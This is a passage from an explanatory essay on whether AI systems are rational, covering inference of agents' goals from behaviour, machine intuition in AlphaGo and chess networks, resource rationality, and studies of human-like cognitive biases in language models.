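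To support this, Gottlieb and colleagues review the ways to change a model's behaviour. Further pretraining weakens a link by training the model on text in which the link fails. A model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after enough ordinary text. Training on human ratings discourages a response by penalising it, as a shock collar discourages a dog from leaving the yard. They set aside changes in temperature because these don't target any particular link.

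Gottlieb and colleagues admit that what a model does in a conversation doesn't always look much like association. For example, a model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. But they reply that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. If a model's beliefs are in its weights, what a user types can't become a belief, and so can't become the model's reason for anything.

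The argument is weakest in its assumption about where beliefs reside. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A passenger who reads that her train leaves from platform 4 and walks there has acted for a reason, even if she has forgotten the number by evening. The text of a conversation might serve as a model's passing judgements. The comparison with conditioning is also weaker than it looks, since a student who loses marks for every invalid proof may learn a rule of logic from it. A more direct test would be to tell a model mid-conversation that one of its premises is false. If it withdrew the conclusions that depended on that premise and kept the others, association alone would be a poor explanation.

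### Skills that nobody can put into words

The word "arational" has a second use, which concerns whether anyone can explain how a system does what it does. Füchslin and Flumini (2022), in *AI as Arational Intelligence?*, give the example of a parent who can ride a bicycle and tell a child how to learn, but can't state a procedure for staying upright. Strong chess players similarly rely on patterns they have absorbed from playing and cannot fully describe.

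A neural network has abilities of this kind. A printout of all its weights would let an engineer copy the network exactly, but Füchslin and Flumini don't accept this as an explanation. They require a description that other people can check and whose parts each mean something in terms of the task. A single weight in a chess network doesn't mean anything in terms of chess.

Füchslin and Flumini use "irrational" to describe how well an agent performs and "arational" to describe how its ability works. A chess program can therefore choose its moves rationally by arational means. A clerk who follows a foolish rule to the letter is the opposite case, because he can explain exactly what he does but does it badly. Even mathematicians usually guess a theorem before they can prove it. It seems obvious that a closed loop that never crosses itself divides a flat surface into an inside and an outside,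 but the proof is hard. Füchslin and Flumini expect an artificial mathematician to need such unexplained guesswork too.

The fact that nobody can explain a network's answers is no evidence that the network is irrational. It may not even be arational in Gottlieb and colleagues' sense. A chess master who can't say why a move looked good may still respond to reasons, for example by dropping the move when someone points out the refutation.

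### One behaviour, opposite goals

Even if a machine has goals, watching it may not reveal whether it pursues them rationally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent in two parts. A reward function *R* scores each action according to the agent's goal, and a planner *p* turns those scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both parts from it.

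Suppose a household robot faces the three choices below. Each of the last three columns lists the score of the option it takes, followed by the score of the option it refuses.

| Robot's choice | Wants tidiness, takes the highest score | Wants mess, takes the lowest score | Wants nothing, follows a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a sock, doesn't leave it | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Empties a bin, doesn't tip it over | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
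| Closes a jar, doesn't spill it | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three explanations fit every choice. The first robot is perfectly rational, and the second wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The same reversal works for any agent. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each goal as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two reversals cancel.

More observation can't help, because the observer in the proof already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the reversed version needs only a short extra instruction to flip the signs. They show that the fixed routine is also close to the simplest possible explanation.

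They also conjecture, with a weaker case, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones. They point out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. This suggests that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but it could still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

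Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less contrived example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her full house loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but given the beliefs that go with each, calling is rational either way.

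Inspecting Alice's decision procedure could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. Researchers can inspect an AI system's internals far more easily than a person's brain. But as Armstrong and Mindermann warn, inspection helps only if the researchers know what the quantities inside stand for.

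### What an observer has to assume

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what agents want and how sensibly they act. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. It rules out interpreting a robot that always tidies up as one that wants mess but tidies by mistake.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, looked for more modest assumptions that would still let an observer infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because an agent could consistently act against its own goals. They therefore added a second assumption, either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its goals in some tasks.

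Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one strong assumption they use is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. When the goal is known, as with a player who is serving and wants to win the game, choices can reveal beliefs instead.

Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards or penalties on some squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and others gave in to nearby temptations. A program inferred the agents' goals from their behaviour, and the researchers measured how much real reward pursuing those goals would earn. When the program started from a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the behaviour, pursuing the inferred goals earned about 85–86% of the maximum reward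 on average. Without that starting point, it earned between −4% and 3%.

However, the program predicted an optimal agent's moves in rearranged grids about as accurately without the near-optimal start (63–72%) as with it (63–64%). A program can thus be completely wrong about an agent's goals and still predict its actions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies.

In this small setting, modest assumptions were enough to tell a biased agent from one with different goals. Shah and colleagues don't prove that such assumptions are always enough, and they call the assumption of uniform planning strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Assuming that a machine is close to optimal also makes it circular to ask whether the machine is irrational by nature, because an observer can then discover mild biases but has already ruled out deep irrationality. Knowing the machine's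 goals would avoid this problem, but it is hard to be sure of them when the machine learned its behaviour from data. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the assumptions behind standard methods of inferring goals are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### A robot that overrules itself

Engineers can sometimes see a source of irrationality in the parts they design, without inferring it from the system's behaviour. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot that has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The shorter route crosses a strip of slightly risky ground. The robot has a short-range policy, which reacts to its latest sensor readings, and a long-range planner, which works out the whole journey. The short-range policy scores the strip as acceptable and recommends stepping towards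 it, while the planner scores it as riskier and recommends a detour.

If the robot follows the most recent recommendation, it may set off on the detour, turn back towards the short cut and then turn away again. Each module is consistent by its own standards, but either route would get the robot to its goal sooner than switching between them. The robot therefore wastes time and energy, much like an agent caught in a money pump. Howard gives this as an illustration, without measurements, but says such disagreements are common in real robots.

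Davidson explained human irrationality in a similar way in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982). He divided the mind into parts that are each fairly rational, and proposed that one part can influence another without giving it a reason. The robot's irrationality is built in, since it comes from the design and not from, say, biases in human text. It is still separable in the engineering sense. Howard suggests weighting the recommendations by confidence, giving one module a veto, or making the robot commit to a plan. Any of these could stop the dithering even if the two modules never agreed about the strip.

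## Can a machine have intuition, and is intuition irrational?

Philosophers and AI researchers argued for decades over whether a machine could have the intuition of a chess master. The argument was mostly about programs that follow explicit rules, and systems that learn from examples have since changed it.

### Dreyfus against Simon

From the 1970s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rule-following machines could not match the intuition of experts. He and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus compares the novice, who applies rules to simple features, to a computer running a program. A chess beginner counts pieces and checks who controls the centre, but an expert just sees what to do. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot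 Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) found no reason to think that the beginner's rules play any part in the expert's performance. If they are right, a program made of such rules works the way a beginner does, only much faster.

Herbert Simon thought intuition was much less mysterious, "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Chase and Simon (1973) discussed an experiment in which chess players looked briefly at a position and then rebuilt it from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players, but their advantage vanished when the pieces stood on random squares. So masters don't have better memories in general. They see a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, so they can recall 20 or more pieces even though short-term memory holds only about five items. On Simon's theory, experts also link patterns to actions, so that a certain arrangement of pawns brings to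 mind a bishop sacrifice. The player once had to work out the idea slowly and now retrieves it from memory.

Gobet and Chassy point out in *Expertise and Intuition* that both men thought intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes long practice. They disagreed about whether an expert's recognition breaks down into separate patterns that a program could store. Dreyfus thought the expert responds to the whole position, which can't be analysed into parts.

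Neither theory fits all the evidence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves, without any holistic grasp of the position, so expert play does not require Dreyfus's kind of intuition. Human experts also calculate more than he allowed. Chess players chose worse moves when researchers gave them a second task that occupied their attention. Simon's theory doesn't explain how a player chooses between the different moves that the chunks in a position may suggest. Expert intuition itself is well established. In one experiment, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved less than 5%.

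### What learned networks changed

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to supply a theory of the task. This removed the Dreyfus brothers' main objection, and they accepted that such networks might show some intelligence. They still doubted that a network would generalise sensibly to new cases.

The brothers illustrated the problem with a story they called a legend. An army trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did well even on photographs it had not seen in training, but failed completely on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. More generally, two networks can agree on every training example and disagree completely about new ones. Human experts mostly agree with one another, and the brothers thought this was because they all start from the same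 taught concepts. A network would probably need a similar start, which nobody knew how to provide. The brothers allowed that chess might be an exception, because human needs and social life hardly matter in it.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go was a harder test than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn in a game of about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs relied on search and simple learned patterns, and they played like strong amateurs. This partly supports Dreyfus, since search alone was less successful in Go than in chess.

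Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learned judgement with search:

1. A policy network looks at the board and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted 57% of them correctly. It takes three milliseconds.
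2. The program then explores possible continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result of that move so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it.
3. At the end of each line, a value network estimates who will win. A cruder and faster policy also plays the game out to the finish, and the program averages the two verdicts.
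4. The program updates the averages for every move along the line and starts again. When time runs out, it plays the move that it has tried most often.

The quick judgement guides the slow one through the bonus. If the policy network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 5%, the search has to try the first move 11 times before its bonus falls to that of the untried second move (0.60/12 = 0.05). The search therefore spends most of its effort on moves the network rates highly, but it can still favour any move with good enough results.

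The network was strong without any search. A version that DeepMind improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The full AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

### Ratings with and without the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games, starting from random play and given only the rules. One network both suggested moves and judged positions, and a search guided by the network usually found better moves than the network's first choice. The researchers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. This resembles Simon's account of a player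 who first works out an idea slowly and later recognises it. AlphaGo Zero also shows that a network can reach expert level in Go without the taught concepts that the Dreyfus brothers thought it would need.

The Elo scale measures players' strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. That is only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, although the ratings come from faster games than that match. Taken at face value, the 2,130-point gap between the network with and without search means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Quick recognition and careful checking are therefore separable in the engineering sense, since a builder can remove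 the search and still have a strong player.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that some commentators first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that the program had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

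The policy network gave move 37 such a low probability that it contributed almost nothing to the move's selection. The search would have had to try a rival move with a probability of 30% about 3,000 times before that rival's bonus fell to that of move 37. The search must have found unusually good results after move 37, or it would not have kept returning to it. So AlphaGo chose the move because of its search results, despite the low probability from the network that imitated human intuition.

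The search behind this move relied on something like intuition as well as calculation, because it depended on the value network, which also evaluates positions in a single step, without an explanation. The 2016 paper appeared before the match, so it doesn't show how much the value network and the games played out to the end each contributed to the move. In the paper's tests, AlphaGo was strongest when it gave the two equal weight.

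### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far quick judgement can go in chess. They had Stockfish, then the strongest chess engine, score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion scores. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these scores. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest, without looking at any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Almost every game leads to positions that the network has never seen, so it can't be relying on memorised positions.

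The researchers also held a tournament between programs with and without search. Its ratings aren't comparable with those from games against humans.

| Program | Network picks a move | Network scores each option | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | – | – | 2711 |

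Search helped both programs that could play either way. It added 440 points or more even to the better of their two networks.

The network's rating on Lichess was also much lower against other programs, at 2299, possibly because it is weak at finishing games. In one position, an earlier, smaller version could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the longer route because both had the top score. That would not matter if it kept to the route, but it does not store a plan between moves and may switch to another on the next move. It sometimes fails to win from a winning position for this reason. Each move is reasonable on its own, but the sequence does not achieve the goal, much as Howard's robot wasted time by switching between two good routes. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them scored above 99%, so the player that reached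 2895 was not entirely free of search.

More recent networks of this kind are also strong. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that a Leela network playing without search won all five games against a human rated above 2100, though this was a small test with only one opponent.

### Answering with and without written steps

A language model can answer at once or write out reasoning first, and in some ways the written steps resemble AlphaGo's search. Written reasoning made models' choices more consistent in Tak and colleagues' tests. In chess, however, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words, although a much smaller network trained only on chess plays like a grandmaster without written reasoning. This shows that a well-trained quick judgement can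 beat a poorly trained slow one, but not that reasoning is useless in chess, because the two kinds of system are trained very differently.

Written reasoning also differs from a game search. The rules of Go determine what each move does and who has won, whatever the network predicts. A model's written steps come from the same network as its quick answer, so they can repeat that answer's mistakes unless something outside the model checks them.

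### When to trust an intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting the failures of expert intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied its successes, such as fire commanders who choose a good plan without comparing options. In their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn them.

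Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who predict the prices of individual shares fail the first condition, because any reliable public cue would already have changed the price. In some environments, feedback teaches the wrong lesson. An early 20th-century physician had frequent hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues to confirm them. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

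Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because a wrong one can feel the same. Experts can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one without noticing the difference. For example, an analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

AlphaGo Zero's training met both conditions almost perfectly. The rules never changed, every game ended with a clear result, and the program played millions of them. Language models learn under more varied conditions. In pretraining, the feedback is immediate and exact, but it depends on which word came next in a text, not on whether the text was true, so a model can learn a popular misconception as thoroughly as a fact. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming comes closer to Go when software can check the answers. Training on human ratings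 is riskier, because a rater who doesn't notice an error may reward it, and the model then learns from misleading feedback as the physician did. No amount of training will produce good intuitions about events that can't be predicted from the available information.

So the same model may deserve trust on one question and not on the next. Even a model trained in a regular environment may become unreliable when the situation changes. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tested a chess network on unfamiliar variants of the game. The network won 24% and drew 41% of its fast games of standard chess on Lichess. In Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns, it won 14% and drew 32%. Its skill clearly carried over in part, but it faced different opponents in the two games, so the results don't show exactly how much weaker it was at Horde.

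### What another sample is worth

Following an intuition that is often wrong may still be rational if finding a better answer would take too long. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea, which they call resource rationality. A mind is resource-rational if it uses the method that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. This standard is close to Russell's bounded optimality.

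Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) applied similar reasoning in *One and Done?*, which starts from evidence that people often base decisions on one or a few samples. A sample is a possible answer that comes to mind, and more plausible answers come to mind more often. Taking more samples would make each decision more accurate but leave time for fewer decisions. The researchers found that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, very few samples can give the best results in the long run.

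Suppose a clerk sorts blurred photographs into equal numbers of cats and dogs. Each glance takes one second and gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the clerk goes with the majority. Filing a photograph and fetching the next takes four seconds. With three glances, the chance that at least two are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. (Two glances are no better than one, because the second can only agree with the first or produce a tie.)

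| Glances | Accuracy | Right per hour | Right minus wrong per hour | Right per hour if filing takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guess) | 50% | 450 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 70% | 504 | 288 | 120 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 403 | 292 | 123 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 335 | 270 | 121 |

The first glance adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, the next two together add 8.4, and the two after that add 5.3. If only right answers count, one glance is best, even though the clerk gets three photographs in ten wrong. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, three glances are slightly better. Three are also best when filing takes 20 seconds, because the extra glances then increase the time per photograph by a smaller proportion.

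The calculation assumes the errors are random. Extra glances can't correct a systematic error, such as a smudge on the lens that makes every cat look like a dog.

### Can every mistake be excused this way?

The obvious objection to resource rationality is that it can be used to excuse any mistake, because a theorist can suppose that avoiding the mistake would have taken more thought than it was worth. If no behaviour could count against the theory, we would learn nothing about people by calling them resource-rational.

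Defenders reply that the theory predicts which mistakes people will make and when. Anchoring is a good test. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then give a much higher estimate of the average than people first asked about $30,000. On the resource-rational account, people start from the first number and adjust it until further adjustment isn't worth the time. They should therefore stay closer to it when saving time matters more and move further away when accuracy matters more. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, varied the penalties for time and error separately and found both effects.

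This reply is good when researchers set the costs before they look at the behaviour, as they did in that experiment, but much weaker when they infer the costs from the mistakes they want to explain. In this theory, whether a method is rational depends on its average results, so the clerk's habit of glancing once can be rational even when it produces a wrong answer.

The trade-off between speed and quality is easier to measure in machines, because an engineer can time each step and compare the results. Playing AlphaGo Zero's first choice would be sensible if it had only a few milliseconds to move. With five seconds available, doing so would lose more than 2,000 rating points, and lack of time would not justify it.

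## Do capable systems make the mistakes that people make?

Psychologists have documented dozens of cognitive biases in people. Capable machines should share these biases if the cause is limits that every busy thinker faces, but if the cause is something peculiar to people, machines should have them only when they learn them from people. Tests of language models and game-playing programs help show whether human-like error rises or falls with capability across systems, and whether a builder can have either one without the other.

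### Twelve puzzles for GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic puzzles from psychology. In one, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. People often choose the second answer, as GPT-3 did, but it can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 solved six of the puzzles, and on the other six it gave the wrong answer that people commonly give.

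Small changes to the puzzles made this resemblance look shallower. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, although most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, it chose A and K. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although 10 cents is the tempting answer. GPT-3 still answered 10 cents when the question said, nonsensically, that the bat cost $1 more than the bat. These famous puzzles were probably in GPT-3's training text, so it may have reproduced some of its human-like answers from there.

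Choices between gambles were a better test, because a program can generate thousands of new ones. On more than 13,000 of them, the largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. Binz and Schulz looked for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky documented in human choices, and found only three. GPT-3's choices changed when the same choice was about losses instead of gains, it chose a sure thing over a slightly better gamble, and it gave more weight to the difference between 1% and 2% than to the difference between 41% and 42%. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found several other human effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring.

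### The rise and fall of the tempting answer

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, made recitation less likely by writing 200 new trick questions, which they gave to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. 150 were short mathematical problems modelled on the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. The other 50 each contained a hidden false assumption. *Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of asking where on their bodies whales have their gills.

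The results for the mathematical problems were:

| Who answered | Right | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models' mistakes mostly had nothing to do with the trick in the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". Curie's right answers were largely accidental, because it tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the question, which happens to solve one type of problem. A trick question can mislead only a model that understands it fairly well, so human-like mistakes became more common as models improved. Davinci-003 made them more often than people did. Hagendorff and Fabi found that models from developers other than OpenAI also made these mistakes. BLOOM gave the tempting answer in 56% of cases and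 LLaMA in 63%.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain davinci-003's failures. When the researchers removed the phrase "more than", which tempts people to subtract one price from the other, the model solved all the bat-and-ball problems. On the questions with hidden false assumptions, it gave the tempting answer 72% of the time. The researchers counted such an answer only if the model could supply the relevant fact when asked directly.

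ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning before answering, but its answers had improved even without this step. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. Davinci-003 could also learn from examples to avoid the traps. On problems like "if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets?", its score rose from 2% to 92% after it saw two solved problems of the same type.

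The ease of that improvement suggests that ChatGPT may instead have seen many puzzles built on the same few templates. OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to check. Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained the models on these particular tests. But strong models still fail on more recent puzzles that don't follow a familiar template, such as Wu and colleagues' problems with hidden impossibilities.

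The errors of language models do not always resemble human ones either. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* classified models' wrong answers to a set of classic tasks and found that most were not the mistakes that people make. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of typically human mistakes, at only 21.7% of its responses.

### Does longer thinking remove a bias?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, automatic thinking, which slower thinking can correct. Models trained to reason at length before answering should therefore be less biased than models that answer at once, and less biased the longer they reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested both predictions on seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen. None was among the strongest models by the time the study appeared in October 2026.

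The questions came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, who wrote 30,000 tests of 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Each test has two versions of a managerial decision. For anchoring, one version simply asks what share of a budget to allocate, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 74%. Kraishan chose five decisions for each of six biases and put every version to each model ten times. The score for a bias is

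score = (average choice with the anchor or other influence − average choice without it) / (number of options − 1),

with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people shift. If an anchor moves a model's average choice from option 4.0 to option 5.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. That was roughly the average for anchoring.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Direction across the seven models |
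|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay near a number they have just seen | +0.16 | Human in all seven |
| Framing | Take different risks when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.34 | Reversed in all seven |
| Loss aversion | Mind a loss more than they value an equal gain | −0.59 | Reversed in all seven |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | Reversed in all seven |
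| Escalation | Put more into a failing plan because they have started it | −0.07 | Reversed in all seven |
| Availability | Judge by how easily examples come to mind | −0.04 | Reversed in six |

Only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable, because each bias was tested with just five decisions. The reasoning models did no better than their counterparts without reasoning. Their scores were on average 0.031 further from zero, a difference that could be due to chance. Within each model, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases either.

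This evidence against longer reasoning is weaker than it first appears, because the amount the models reasoned often didn't match what Kraishan asked for. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the Qwen models used more than 1,000 even when told to use none. Only Claude's reasoning increased with the limit, from zero to an average of 620 tokens, which is still short. The results don't show what effect tens of thousands of tokens would have.

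The negative scores are also hard to interpret. Kraishan treats any score other than zero as a flaw, reasoning that the two versions of a decision differ only in something irrelevant. But he also points out that an agent that only maximised expected money would get a strongly negative score on the loss-aversion questions. If so, a perfectly consistent agent would fail that part of the test, and the largest score in the table may reflect an unusual attitude to risk rather than irrationality.

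Anchoring is harder to explain away, because a number in a question has no bearing on the right budget. GPT-3 had shown no anchoring in 2023, so this bias did not simply fade as models improved, although the two studies used different tests. Kraishan found that telling the model to repeat every number in the question before answering may help. This lowered the anchoring score on all five decisions, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

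Results from other recent tests also vary by bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models of similar size but had no comparable advantage on other biases. Larger models were generally less biased, though the benefit of size levelled off. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the card puzzle that GPT-3 had solved in only one order, the models were more accurate than the human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But they showed signs of availability bias when they judged word frequency, and the results depended on the language, which suggests that the bias does not come entirely from a model's general reasoning ability.

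### Stronger than in people

Some biases are larger in language models than in humans. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would produce better results overall, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

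In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when a change in the question reversed what "no" meant. The human participants didn't have this bias. If one nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake and another asks whether she should keep quiet about it, a model that answers "no" to both gives them opposite advice.

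A bias of this kind can distort other findings. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models' morals match people's were unsound. The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found is better supported because it appeared again in a second study and, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, across different models, prompts and types of dilemma. Even so, testing a single wording is never enough to show that a model shares a human attitude, because the wording may be producing the answer.

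### Learned from us?

The simplest explanation for human-like biases is that humans wrote the training text. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, argues that pretraining rewards imitation, so a model that learns chess from written games gets as much credit for predicting the loser's moves as the winner's. On this view, any rationality such a model shows is an imitation of the rational parts of its training text. The post calls this rationality brittle, because something in a conversation could lead the model to imitate an angry or foolish person instead.

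One commenter replied that text often gives the result of someone's reasoning without the steps. To predict the result, a model may have to develop its own way of reaching it, which needn't have the same flaws. The post's argument also applies less well to later stages of training. The post concedes in a footnote that these may make a difference, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers does reward a model for being right. The argument also doesn't predict which errors a model will learn, since human writing contains both fallacies and textbooks that correct them. It can't easily explain why Kraishan's models tended in the opposite direction from people on framing.

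A more precise question is which stage of training produces the biases. There was some reason to suspect the later stages, because models often look more biased after developers train them to follow instructions. One example is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model T5 scored −0.03 on one measure of this bias after pretraining and 0.50 after instruction training. But instruction training could be revealing a tendency the model already had.

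Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different sets of instructions, and swapped the sets:

1. They trained each model on its own instructions and, separately, on the other model's instructions, which gave four combinations.
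2. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings, to see how much of a bias was luck.
3. They measured 32 biases in every resulting model and treated the scores as a profile.
4. They checked whether the profiles were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same instructions.

Pretraining mattered more than instructions. The researchers measured how much more the members of a group resemble one another than they resemble outsiders, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two sets of instructions.

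However, a score of 0.104 is low, and the two families overlapped considerably. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining had more influence than instructions, but not that it determined a model's biases. Chance also affected the results. Even after averaging three runs, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the original models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Most of the models in the main experiment were also trained with a method that saves computation by adjusting relatively few weights, which may have limited how much the instructions could change them.

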